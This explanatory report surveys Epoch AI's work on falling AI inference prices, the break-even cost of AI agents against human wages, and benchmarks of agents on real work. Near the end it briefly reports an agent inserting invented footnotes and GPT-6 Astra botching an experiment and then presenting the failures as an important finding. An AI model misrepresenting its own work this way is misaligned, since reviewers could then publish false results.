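# Epoch AI on the falling price of AI and the cost of AI agents compared with wages

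## What has to be counted when an AI agent is compared with a paid worker?

Epoch AI is a nonprofit research organisation that collects data on artificial intelligence (AI) and estimates what goes into AI systems, what they can do and how they affect the economy. It makes no policy recommendations. According to Epoch AI's *Making sense of AI*, it began in 2021 as a group of volunteers compiling data on hundreds of machine learning models. The volunteers founded the organisation after the success of a 2022 paper on the computing power used in training. Most of its money comes from grants and donations, and it also does contract work for AI companies and governments. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, commissioned FrontierMath, Epoch's best-known test for AI models. Epoch's director, Jaime Sevilla, acknowledged in *What is Epoch?* (2025) that Epoch had disclosed this funding only to contributors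 who asked, and called that a mistake.

Epoch AI publishes in several formats that differ in authority. Papers and reports are its formal research. Data Insights are short, visual pieces on a single trend. Gradient Updates is a weekly newsletter of opinionated commentary, and Epoch AI describes its posts as the views of their authors, "not necessarily endorsed by Epoch as a whole". Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) counts 36 Data Insights and 37 Gradient Updates that year. The newsletter's writers sometimes disagree with Epoch's own data work. In Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a Gradient Updates post, Jean-Stanislas Denain called an earlier Data Insight on falling AI prices less than ideal evidence, partly because it did not account for the newer models that reason at length.

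Much of this work bears on whether an AI agent can do a task for less than an employer would pay a person to do it. The answer depends heavily on which costs the comparison includes.

### Basic terms

Inference means running a trained AI model to answer a question or do a task. A developer can spread the one-time cost of training over all its users, but every use of the model adds an inference cost. Providers meter inference in tokens, which are units of text. The investment firm BOND, citing OpenAI, puts 100 tokens at about 75 English words. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Anthropic charges $8 per million tokens that its model Claude Fable 5.2 reads and $40 per million that it writes. At that price, $40 buys about 750,000 words of output, roughly the length of eight novels.

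A benchmark is a standard test for AI models. GPQA Diamond, for example, is a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level physics, chemistry and biology. To compare prices over time, researchers pick a fixed score on a benchmark, called a performance level, and look for the cheapest model that reaches it at each date.

Reasoning models complicate the comparison because one model can have many different costs per question, depending on how much reasoning its user allows. Developers train these models to write a long chain of intermediate steps before answering, and the customer pays for those steps as tokens. *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, explains that accuracy on many tasks keeps improving as more money is spent on running the model.

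An agent is a model inside a program that gives it tools, such as a browser or a code editor, and returns the results so that it can take the next step. A run may involve a great many steps, all of which use tokens. The evaluation group METR measures how difficult a task agents can manage and expresses the result as a time horizon, using the method set out in its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of mostly software tasks and records how long they take. It then runs the agent six times on each task and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human working time. The time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. The best models are becoming too capable for this method to measure reliably. In May 2026 METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had,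 and in November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure.

A time horizon measures the length of a task by how long it takes a person. Agents usually finish several times faster when they succeed. The horizon gives a rough probability of success on a task of a given length, and it does not include prices. In a post for METR (2026), one of the measure's creators corrected the misreading that an employer can hand over every task shorter than the horizon to an agent.

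### Price per token, cost per question and cost per accepted task

Price per token is what the provider charges, and cost per question is that price multiplied by the number of tokens a model uses to answer one benchmark question. The two can move in opposite directions. Denain compares two OpenAI models that each solved roughly 27% of FrontierMath. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens, and in December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. The total cost fell only about threefold, which implies that the newer model's price per token was nearly three times as high, so a buyer who looked only at that price would have concluded that AI was getting more expensive.

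A moderately priced model can also be expensive to use if its answers are long. O'Shei (2026), in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*, reports that Fable 5.2 averaged $26.54 and 45 minutes per benchmark task when the independent tester Artificial Analysis ran it. The model wrote almost four times as much as the median competitor.

Cost per accepted task is everything an employer spends to get one result good enough to use, including failed attempts and the time of whoever checks the work. The $26.54 figure omits most of this, since it averages over right and wrong answers and leaves out the cost of anyone's time. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) estimates a price "per completed task" and finds no established decline in it once quality is held constant. The paper calculates this price from the posted price and the tokens a model uses on a fixed set of tests. It doesn't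 count human review, so despite its name the figure is closer to a cost per question.

Work that is good enough to use must also meet a stricter standard than a correct answer on a test. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) point out in *We tried to automate Epoch* that benchmark makers often stick to tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train their models specifically to do well on benchmarks. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch's office, and none met the standard Epoch sets for employees.

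### Why spending can rise while prices fall

Denain distinguishes two reasons why the price of a given level of performance falls. Tokens of a given quality get cheaper, because developers can train small models to imitate large ones and because chips and software improve. Models also learn to reach the same answer in fewer tokens.

Neither process makes the newest capabilities cheap at first. Denain was replying to the philosopher Toby Ord, who argues that recent training methods help models mainly by letting them use longer outputs productively. If so, each newly feasible task requires expensive inference. Denain largely accepts this and disputes only that the cost stays high. He imagines a job that the first capable AI can do for $50,000. At the fastest rate of decline he considers plausible, the price would fall to $5,000 after one year and $500 after two. A firm that keeps moving on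 to the newest and hardest jobs would never pay the $500 price, because by then it would be paying the high initial price for a different job.

The price records fit this account. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) find that much of the recent progress on advanced benchmarks was possible only with costlier models, even as the price of a given score fell by a factor of five to ten each year. Zhu finds that the average posted price per token of the models on sale rose by about 7% a year between January 2025 and July 2026. Over the same period, the price at constant quality fell by about 40% a year, so buyers were getting much more capable models for slightly more money per token.

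The comparison with wages therefore depends partly on how long AI has been able to do the job. Inference may be a trivial expense for work that models mastered two years ago but a serious one for work they have only just become able to do.

### The break-even formula

*Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) proposes a simple way to include the cost of failed attempts. If a model answers correctly with probability p, and each attempt is independent, it needs 1/p attempts on average to get one correct answer, so the expected cost of a success is the cost of an attempt divided by p. The paper applies this to models from 2024 and early 2025, pricing each problem at the cheaper of the model and a human expert. On problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics contest, the average was $14.67 when GPT-4o mini was the only alternative to the expert, and $2.03 when the reasoning model o3-mini was,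 even though o3-mini's tokens cost more. For adding two-digit numbers, however, o3-mini cost about twenty times as much as GPT-4o mini.

Their measure leaves out human checking, which is easy to add. Let a be the inference cost of one attempt, v the cost of having a person check it, and p the probability that the checker accepts the result. Then:

**expected cost per accepted task = (a + v) / p**

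The agent's cost should be compared with the number of hours a person would need, multiplied by the full hourly cost of employment, which includes the wage, payroll taxes, benefits and other overheads. Those hours are uncertain. METR times people who are new to the project, and thinks they probably take longer than an insider would. But it leaves out people who tried and failed, which makes tasks look shorter. If an employer also reviews human work, the human cost includes that review.

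In an invented example, a person who costs $60 an hour takes two hours to do a task, for a total of $120. An AI agent's attempt at the same task costs $5 in inference. A reviewer, also at $60 an hour, spends fifteen minutes checking each attempt, which adds $15, and accepts half of them. The agent's cost per accepted task is therefore (5 + 15) / 0.5 = $40, a third of the human cost. The cost ratio, which divides the inference cost of a successful run by what a person would earn for the task, leaves out review and failed attempts, so it is only $5 to $120, or about 4%.

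| Change to the invented example | Inference per attempt | Checking per attempt | Share accepted | Cost per accepted task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $5.00 | $15.00 | 50% | $40 |
| Inference 13 times cheaper | $0.38 | $15.00 | 50% | about $31 |
| Free inference | $0 | $15.00 | 50% | $30 |
| Checking takes half as long | $5.00 | $7.50 | 50% | $25 |
| Reviewer accepts more | $5.00 | $15.00 | 80% | $25 |

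*The plunging price of thought* (Emberson and Roodman, 2026) estimates that the cost per question falls about 13-fold in a year. A cut of that size saves $9 here, and free inference would save only a dollar more, because the reviewer still has to read two attempts for every one accepted. Halving the reviewer's time saves more than either. In a comment under the newsletter summary of that report, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), a reader posting as Mira guessed that the price of finished work should fall much more slowly than 13-fold a year once retries and human sign-off are counted. The arithmetic supports that guess wherever checking already costs more than inference. For a long agent run that costs hundreds of dollars and takes minutes to verify, cheaper inference would still bring most of the saving.

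The agent breaks even when ($5 + $15) / p equals $120, which gives p = 1/6, so an agent that fails five times out of six would cost no more than the person. This low threshold depends on quick checking. If the reviewer needed an hour for each attempt, the agent would have to succeed 54% of the time to break even.

### What the formula assumes

The formula assumes that attempts are independent, that checking is reliable, that there are no set-up costs and that undetected errors do no damage. Attempts are not independent for at least some agents. METR found that an agent built on GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and gave mixed results on the rest. Retrying the tasks it always fails adds to the cost without producing a success.

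Suppose, in the invented example, that the agent always succeeds on half the tasks and always fails on the rest. It then makes sense to try each task once and give the failures to a person, at an average cost of $20 + 0.5 × $120 = $80. The average saving per task drops from $80 to $40. The break-even point stays the same, because one attempt is worth making whenever p × $120 exceeds $20.

Set-up costs include writing instructions, connecting tools and supplying background that an employee already knows. METR's tasks are self-contained by design, while most real work draws on earlier conversations and familiarity with the project, so such tests understate these costs. Ten hours of preparation at $60 an hour adds $6 per task if the employer has a hundred similar tasks, but $120 per task if there are only five, which makes the agent more expensive than the worker.

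Undetected errors can cost more than everything else. If one accepted result in twenty contains a mistake that later costs $2,000, the expected damage is $100 per task, which raises the agent's cost from $40 to $140. People make undetected mistakes too, so the comparison should use the difference between the two error rates. According to the post for METR, some tasks where reliability is critical and checking is hard need success rates above 98% before automation is worthwhile. An employer can spend less on review, but more errors will then get through, so the budget has to include both v and the expected damage.

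Checking may also get harder as agents improve. The same post warns that an AI that needs half as many human interventions will probably fail in more complicated ways, with each failure taking more labour to fix. The fifteen minutes of checking in the example might be enough for a two-hour task, but the reviewer could need a day for a task that would take a person a week.

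## How fast has the price of a given level of AI performance fallen?

The break-even formula includes the inference cost of each attempt, which depends on how cheaply any model can do work of the required quality. METR (2026) calls the lowest cost of reaching a fixed benchmark score "expenditure at fixed score" and points out that it is finite only for a model that can reach the score. A performance level therefore has no recorded price until a model first reaches it.

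Estimates of the price decline range from about 40% a year to 900-fold a year. Something that costs $1 today would cost 60 cents in twelve months at the slowest rate and about a tenth of a cent at the fastest. The estimates differ this much mainly because the studies price different things and compare different sets of models.

### Price per token, 2021 to early 2025

Later studies usually compare their results with Epoch AI's *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks*, a Data Insight that Ben Cottier and three colleagues published in March 2025. The Data Insight uses six benchmarks: GPQA Diamond (science), MMLU (general knowledge), HumanEval (coding), MATH-500 and MATH level 5 (mathematics), and Chatbot Arena, where people compare two chatbots' answers and vote for the better one.

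Providers charge more for the tokens a model writes (output) than for those it reads (input), so the researchers averaged the two prices, giving the input price three times the weight. GPT-4 cost $30 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens, so its average price was (3 × $30 + $60) / 4 = $37.50 per million tokens. The researchers left out reasoning models because their long answers make a price per token misleading.

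They then treated every record score set by a new model as a performance level. For each level, they went through the models in order of release and kept only those that reached it at a lower price than all earlier models that had done so. This left 36 distinct prices across all the levels. They then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of price against date, which assumes that the price falls by the same percentage every month. They reported a rate only where they had at least four prices.

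The rates of price decline ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year, with a median of 50-fold. When Cottier and colleagues dropped data from before January 2024, the median rose to 200-fold. They warned that the fastest declines were recent and might not last.

GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond, 33%, shows how the method works:

| Date | Cheapest model so far at GPT-4's level | Actual price per million tokens | Price on the fitted line |
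|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | $37.50 | $53.03 |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | $15.00 | $4.68 |
| February 2024 | Mistral Large | $6.00 | $1.49 |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | $0.50 | $1.38 |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | $0.13 | $0.70 |
| December 2024 | Phi 4 | $0.12 | $0.08 |

The actual price of this level of performance fell about 310-fold in 21 months, or about 26-fold a year. The study's figure is 40-fold a year because its fitted line starts above the actual price and ends below it. The line is steeper because four of the six prices date from the six months between November 2023 and May 2024, when the price dropped from $15 to 13 cents. By May 2024, 14 months after GPT-4's release, nearly all of the fall had happened, and the price barely changed over the next seven months.

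The 900-fold rate is much more fragile. It is the rate for matching GPT-4o's score on GPQA Diamond, and it is based on four prices: $7.50 in May 2024, $6.00 in June, $2.19 in September and $0.12 in December. The price fell about 60-fold in seven months, which the annual rate extrapolates to a full year. The December price is for Phi 4, a small Microsoft model that scored 53%, exactly the score required. When Cottier and colleagues compared two sets of results for the same models on this benchmark, the scores differed by 2.9 percentage points on average, so another run of the test could easily have excluded Phi 4. The other three prices alone would give a rate of about 30-fold a year.

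With so few prices, even the type of regression can change the estimated rate of decline. *Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve roughly every two months* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, estimated how long the cost of a given score on the coding benchmark Aider Polyglot took to halve. On the same data, an ordinary regression of cost on date gave 2.43 months, or about a 30-fold decline per year, and a regression of date on cost gave 1.03 months, or about a 3,200-fold decline per year.

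Cottier and colleagues also checked whether the price per token fell at about the same rate as the cost of running a whole benchmark. The trends were similar for the six performance levels where they could estimate both. The largest gap was for Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on GPQA Diamond, where the price per token fell 400-fold a year and the cost of the evaluation fell 200-fold. This supports using the price per token for the older models in the study, but it provides little evidence about the reasoning models they left out.

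The researchers were less able to deal with overfitting. Developers may train a model on benchmark questions by accident, or design its training with a benchmark in mind. A cheap model can then match an expensive one on the test while being worse at other tasks. The researchers thought overfitting had become more common since 2024, which is also when the fastest price declines began.

### Cost per question, 2023 to 2026

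In September 2026 Emberson and Roodman replaced the price per token with the cost per question, which allowed them to include reasoning models. They looked for the cheapest way to reach each score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess. According to Zhu, they searched across models, reasoning settings and token budgets. A capable model that reasons briefly can therefore reach a score for less money than a weaker model that reasons at length, even if its tokens cost more.

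Roodman and Bye find that the cost of achieving a given benchmark score has fallen by 47% a quarter since 2023. After four quarters, about 8% of the original cost remains (0.53⁴), a 13-fold annual decline. Costs fell more slowly for games, at 7- to 10-fold a year, and faster for mathematics, at 16- to 19-fold. In one example from their summary, an OpenAI reasoning model released in January 2025 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for 30 cents a question. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question. Roodman and Bye caution against reading their numbers as exact and note that benchmarks are an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in the market.

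How fast the cost of a level of AI performance falls depends strongly on how long ago a model first reached it. When the level is new, the cost falls 66% a quarter, or 75-fold a year. Two years later, it is falling 32% a quarter, or 4.7-fold a year. Roodman and Bye suggest that a company can charge a premium while it is the only one offering that level, and that competitors and better technology then bring the price down.

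The rates in the March 2025 study varied so much partly because some performance levels were newer than others. The study tracked the price of matching GPT-3's score on MMLU for almost three years, but it tracked the price of matching GPT-4o's score on GPQA Diamond for only seven months, when that level was new and its price was falling fastest. If the rate of decline slowed steadily from 75-fold a year to 4.7-fold a year over two years, a study of the first seven months would report about 50-fold a year, and a study of the full two years would report about 19-fold.

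That difference is large, but far smaller than the one between 9-fold and 900-fold. Small samples and the events of 2024 probably account for some of the rest. When Cottier and colleagues used only data from 2024 onward, prices fell faster even for performance levels that models had reached before 2024. If a level's age were the only influence, the price declines at those levels should have slowed.

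A single annual rate is therefore a poor forecast for an employer. The cost of a task that models have only just become able to do may fall very quickly. For a task they could already do well two years ago, a better guess is that the cost will fall 4.7-fold a year.

### Why other studies find slower declines

*The Price of Progress*, by Gundlach and colleagues, also measures the cost of running a benchmark, but it estimates that the cost of a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year, far less than the 50-fold median in the March 2025 study. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used by archived prices from April 2024 to November 2025. Their main results cover models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price. For these, the cost fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 11.7-fold on a mathematics test based on the AIME contest. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of software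 engineering, it fell an estimated 4.7-fold, but with only 13 data points, the 90% confidence interval ran from a price increase to a 32-fold decline.

Gundlach and colleagues give three reasons for the gap. They count the extra tokens that reasoning models use, their data begin in 2024 and so miss the earliest and possibly fastest declines, and they have nearly ten times as many models per benchmark. The third reason is especially important because a single model changed the 900-fold estimate so much.

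Their results are easier to reconcile with the September 2026 report. Both studies find the fastest declines in mathematics, and the 13-fold average is well inside the confidence interval for the AIME-style test, though slightly above the one for GPQA Diamond. Gundlach and colleagues also find the same unevenness, with prices falling 31-fold a year among models in their highest band of GPQA Diamond scores and 1.7-fold in the lowest.

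They also measured the cost of running the best models available at each date, and found that it rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year as models grew larger and reasoned for longer. This fits Toby Ord's argument about the rising cost of agents.

Zhu's index falls by about 40% a year, or 1.7-fold, much more slowly than any of these estimates. The method comes from official price statistics. Zhu combined scores from 64 benchmarks into one measure of capability, then regressed posted prices on capability and month. The month effects show how the price of a constant level of capability changed between January 2025 and July 2026. The index covers all models on sale, including many that a cost-conscious buyer would never choose, while the other studies follow the cheapest or most efficient ones.

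That choice explains only part of the gap. When Zhu instead followed the cheapest model above a fixed level of capability, the price fell 37% a year for the median level of January 2025 and 57% a year for a level that only the top quarter of models had reached. The faster decline at the higher level fits the pattern of age, but both declines are far slower than 13-fold a year.

Token use may explain much of the remaining difference. Zhu's index measures the price per token, so it misses any saving from a model that reaches the same answer with fewer tokens. In the period Gundlach and colleagues studied, however, reasoning models had increased token use. Accounting for the number of tokens used can therefore make the measured decline faster or slower, depending on the period.

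It is also harder for a model to do well on a broad measure of capability than on a single test. A small model that happens to be good at GPQA Diamond can set a new low price for that benchmark, but it will have less effect on an index based on dozens of tests.

| Study | What it prices | Models it follows | Period | Annual decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cottier and colleagues | Tokens | Cheapest at each score, without reasoning models | November 2021 to February 2025 | 9- to 900-fold, median 50-fold |
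| Gundlach and colleagues | A run of a benchmark | Unbeaten on both score and price | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5- to 10-fold |
| Emberson and Roodman | A benchmark question | Cheapest model and setting at each score | Since 2023 | 13-fold |
| Zhu | Tokens | All on sale, adjusted for capability | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.7-fold (about 40%) |

Zhu's number is uncertain too. The first version of the paper, from August 2026, reported a faster decline of 0.73 log points a year, or about half. Zhu corrected this in November because the final month's prices came from a different source, which accounted for most of that month's apparent fall. The corrected decline is 0.51 log points a year, or about 40%, with a 95% interval of 10% to 59%. The index did not fall between January and July 2026, although GPT-5.6 Luna appeared only at the very end of that period.

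Zhu's work also gives some idea of how much overfitting might matter. Six of the ten benchmarks that link older and newer models in the capability measure behaved differently for models released in different years, as they would if newer models had trained on the questions. Removing those six barely changed the ranking of models, but it reduced the estimated annual price decline from 53% to 30% under one standard correction for measurement error. Other differences between generations of models could produce the same pattern, so the six benchmarks may not have leaked into training data. Still, the result shows that a price trend can depend heavily on a few suspect benchmarks, which could also affect the other three studies.

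Zhu found no clear trend in the price per completed task, but had only one measurement of each model's token use, taken in the summer of 2026, and applied it to all earlier months. The data also covered only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest costs in the September 2026 report. Zhu withdrew the first version's finding about the price per task, and the new results neither support nor contradict the 13-fold estimate.

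Zhu found that the posted price of a model already on sale fell by only about 7% a year. Nearly all of the overall decline came from new models, and half of it came in two months, February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data. A firm that builds an agent around one model and never replaces that model will therefore miss most of the savings. Switching requires new tests and sometimes new instructions, and none of the four studies accounts for that work.

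### Do investors pay for the low prices?

AI companies have made large losses, so their prices may not cover their costs. Nils H. Lehr argued in a comment under Roodman and Bye's summary that prices fall partly because firms subsidise their users with investors' money. He guessed that the price curve would be much flatter if Epoch added the companies' losses to the price.

A constant subsidy can keep prices low, but subsidies must keep growing to produce a continuing decline. If a company's costs never changed and its price covered them exactly at the start, a 13-fold annual decline would leave the price covering less than 8% of the cost after one year and about 0.6% after two. Growing subsidies could explain part of a rapid fall over a few months, but they are an implausible explanation for a trend that has lasted several years.

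Shrinking profit margins could have a similar effect. If a company first sells a new capability at five times its cost and competition then forces the price down to cost, the price falls fivefold without technical progress. This can happen only once for each level of performance, but it could account for a good part of the steep early decline.

Cottier and colleagues at Epoch wrote that reduced profit margins might explain some of the price drops but that they "didn't find clear evidence for this". They did not model the causes of the decline, so the lack of clear evidence is a weak reason to rule margins out.

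Gundlach and colleagues test this better by looking at open-weight models, whose developers have published the trained model for download. Anyone with suitable chips can run these models, so competition between hosts should keep their prices close to the cost of running them. Among models that no earlier one had beaten on score and price, open-weight prices fell 4.6-fold a year on GPQA Diamond, compared with 5.3-fold for all models, and 4.7-fold on the AIME-style test, compared with 11.7-fold. If these differences are taken at face value, competition and changing margins would account for a factor of between 1.2 and 2.5 a year. After also removing the effect of cheaper hardware, the researchers attribute a decline of about 3-fold a year to better algorithms.

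These estimates are rough. The confidence intervals for open-weight models and for all models overlap widely, and investors may subsidise the companies that host open-weight models too. Still, subsidies alone can't easily explain a price decline of more than 4-fold a year for open-weight models.

The level of the subsidy matters more for an employer's budget, because prices could rise if investors stopped covering losses. If providers had to double their prices, a 13-fold annual decline would cancel the increase in a little over three months, but the slower decline in Zhu's index would take about 16 months. A shortage of computing power could make it take longer.

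## Does a finished piece of work cost less when an AI agent does it?

In December 2025 Toby Ord argued that agents might need ever more inference for longer tasks, in which case cheaper answers to benchmark questions would not help employers much. Time horizons had grown exponentially for seven years, while models, by Ord's count, had become about 4,000 times larger and generated about 100,000 times as many tokens per task. If the tasks that agents can do become three times longer each year and cost three times as much, agents stay equally competitive with people. If the cost grows faster than the length, the best agents become less competitive even as they improve. Ord compared them to Formula 1 cars, which show what is possible but are not practical.

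### What Ord's hourly costs measure

Ord takes the cost of a task at the agent's 50% time horizon and divides it by the time a person would need. An agent that costs $20 to run on a task that would take a person two hours therefore costs $10 an hour, however long the agent runs.

METR's headline results don't provide this figure. METR tries to measure the best an agent can do, so it keeps spending until performance stops improving, and sometimes long after that. Ord instead used a chart, published with METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5, that plots each agent's time horizon against the budget per task. Each curve rises steeply at first and then flattens. Ord marked the "sweet spot", where the hourly cost is lowest, and the "saturation point", where spending 10% more lengthens the horizon by only 1%.

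The human engineers in the chart cost $120 an hour. At their sweet spots, the agents cost from 40 cents an hour for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $40 for OpenAI's o3. Longer tasks cost much more per hour. Grok 4 cost $13 an hour by the time its curve flattened, and o3 cost $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour for 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour for two-hour tasks. The total cost therefore rose 24-fold, from about $10 to $240, for a task less than three times as long, and the agent would also fail half the time.

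Ord called this moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially. The chart covered only a few models, and METR had estimated the costs of o3 and GPT-5 from the price of o1, an older and particularly expensive model. Ord thought the true costs might be several times lower and advised against relying on the comparison with human pay.

### Why the cost of a fixed task can fall while the frontier gets more expensive

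Ord has also argued that training models to reason for longer creates a lasting cost, because someone has to pay for the extra reasoning every time the model is used. Denain replied in early 2026 that newer models soon reach the same result with fewer tokens, as in the FrontierMath comparison, where the cost fell to a third of what it had been in eight months.

Both can be right. If time horizons double every three months, the longest task an agent can do becomes about six times longer in eight months. If the hourly cost stayed constant, a firm that always gave its agents the longest feasible task would pay about six times as much per task. If costs fell as they did on FrontierMath, a firm that kept giving them the original task would pay a third as much. Epoch's Ben Cottier calls these two trends scaling and efficiency in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*. Cottier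 was concerned that testing new capabilities thoroughly might cost millions of dollars a year, even though many people could soon use them cheaply.

How long an employer has to wait for an agent to cost no more than an engineer depends on which price trend applies to agents. In Ord's most expensive case, o3 costs $350 an hour and the engineer costs $120. The agent's cost would fall to the engineer's in about three months at the 66% quarterly decline that Roodman and Bye found for new performance levels, in about eight months at the pace of Denain's example, and in about two years at the 40% annual decline in Zhu's index. Ord's prediction that practical use will lag behind the time-horizon trend is plausible in all three cases, but a three-month lag would hardly matter to most firms.

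### What successful runs cost

A 2026 reply to Ord disputed the $350 figure itself. It estimated the cost of individual runs in METR's records by multiplying the tokens in each run by the model's average price per token, then compared this with the cost of human labour for the same task. For successful runs on tasks close to each model's 50% time horizon, the median ratio of AI cost to human cost was about 3% for the best recent models, and it had not risen as horizons grew from minutes to hours.

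The two results differ so much because Ord divided a maximum budget by a typical task length. Suppose an agent's horizon is 1.6 hours. That horizon depends partly on its successes with much longer tasks, so the budget has to be large enough for a four-hour task. Ord's method divides that budget by 1.6 hours, although the agent spends far less on most 1.6-hour tasks. GPT-5's median cost for a successful run on tasks of one to two hours was $1.29, while Ord's method requires a budget of more than $10 to reach a horizon in that range. Across the models, the method overstated the median hourly cost by a factor of 9 to 64, and an error that varies this much could also create a false trend.

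The reply's author also estimated how much slower progress would look if firms refused to pay much for inference. For each model, the author calculated the longest task it had at least a 50% chance of completing within a spending cap. This length doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months, both with no cap and with caps of a quarter, an eighth and a thirty-second of human cost. For a two-hour task that costs $120 in human labour, the tightest cap is $3.75. Some models exceeded that cap, but enough stayed under it for the trend to continue.

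This is good evidence that inference costs have not been driving the growth in time horizons, but weaker evidence about the price of finished work. The 3% figure covers only successful runs, and agents probably succeed most often on cheap tasks. Including failures raised the median for o1-preview, o1 and o3, whose failed attempts are expensive, but barely changed it for most other models. But the median is the cost of a typical run, and an employer has to pay for every run. If half the runs fail and failures cost as much as successes, inference costs about 6% of human pay per success.

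None of these figures includes human checking. The author suggests that firms can retry the failures they identify, but someone has to identify them. In the earlier invented example of a two-hour task, a cost ratio of 3% means $3.60 of inference per attempt. If checking each attempt costs $15 and half the attempts are accepted, the break-even formula gives about $37 per accepted task, or 31% of the human cost. Checking accounts for four-fifths of the $37. The agent remains cheaper than the person until each check takes about 56 minutes, nearly half the time the person would need to do the task.

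### Freelance projects that a client would accept

The Remote Labor Index tests agents on work that people have sold. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) and the data company Scale AI built it from 240 projects by freelancers on Upwork, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human judges compare the agent's work with a professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The projects took people a median of 11.5 hours and an average of 28.9 hours.

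Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 produced acceptable work on 16.1% of the projects in July 2026, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026). The best agent had managed 2.5% when the index came out eight months earlier. CAIS capped spending at $150 per project for Fable 5, whose tokens cost more, and at $50 for the other models. Part of the improvement came from a second agent that inspected the files as a demanding client would and sent them back for correction until they passed or the budget ran out.

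The projects were worth just over $144,000 in total, or about $600 each. An employer who tries every project once with an agent, and gives the failures to a freelancer, saves $600 whenever the agent succeeds. Multiplying $600 by the share of acceptable work gives the most that the employer can spend per attempt, including checking, without losing money:

| Model | Acceptable work | Spending cap per project | Break-even spending per project |
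|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 16.1% | $150 | about $97 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | $50 | about $50 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | $50 | about $38 |

An agent that used its whole budget would therefore save nothing, even before counting the cost of checking its work. The real result could be better if many runs stopped below the cap, or worse if the successful projects were cheaper than average. An employer who could predict which projects would succeed would do much better than one who tried them all.

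This result differs from the 3% cost ratio mainly because these agents fail far more often than an agent at its 50% time horizon, and because the people cost less. They cost about $21 an hour ($600 divided by 28.9 hours), while Ord's engineers cost $120 an hour.

Checking is also difficult to automate. CAIS's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes an AI judge that opened each file in a real application and decided whether a client would accept the work. CAIS calibrated the judge on earlier models, but it then overestimated GPT-5.5's success rate almost threefold and Opus 4.8's about 2.5-fold, as 新智元 reports. GPT-5.5 had submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, but its actual 3D model was crude and untextured, which a reviewer would notice only by opening the model. The cost of checking such work includes specialist software and someone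 who knows how to use it.

### Agents on Epoch's own work

Freelance projects come with a written brief and a fixed set of files, but much office work depends on knowing what colleagues want. Epoch has tried to test agents on such work by giving them its own jobs. In *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), Epoch senior researcher Anson Ho explained that another benchmark would not be enough, because models had already matched industry experts on GDPval, OpenAI's collection of realistic job tasks, yet the economic effects of AI remained small.

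In February 2026, Ho chose three tasks and spent 30 to 60 minutes on each, trying to get an agent to do it. None of the results met the standard, which was that Ho would use them in practice.

| Task | Result | Ho's forecast for the end of 2026 | Even odds of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the interactive website of an economic model with over forty parameters | A working site with wrong predictions and missing features | 10% | Late 2027 |
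| Write a newsletter article from supplied data | A readable draft with so many small errors that Ho preferred to start again | 5% | Late 2028 or early 2029 |
| Move a finished article from Google Docs to Substack and Epoch's website | Main text copied to Substack, with invented footnotes | 10% | Mid-2028 |

In failed attempts like these, the human's time cost more than the tokens. Ho gave the article's AI author about forty comments over two rounds and did not end up using the draft. Publishing an article normally takes Ho about two hours, so spending half an hour to an hour with an unsuccessful agent adds 25–50% to the work. Ho also had to watch the agent closely. At one point its cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the garbled footnotes to more than ten thousand subscribers.

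Ho does not expect to be redundant by 2029, even if AI succeeds at all three tasks. If an AI learned to prepare good questions for Epoch's podcast, for example, the staff would shift their time to asking good follow-up questions during the recording. Ho thinks people who equate a job with a short list of tasks will expect automation too early.

Epoch repeated the exercise more systematically in October. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Kelly Hong and Greg Burnham gave six models 11 tasks covering graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres and experiment design. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, roughly the information a new employee would get, and one attempt at each task without human help.

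The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong and colleagues warn against treating this as 65% of the way to automation, because the models may have met the easier requirements. In one pilot experiment, for instance, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented those failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. A reviewer would have to repeat the experiment, or might publish a false result if they missed the mistake.

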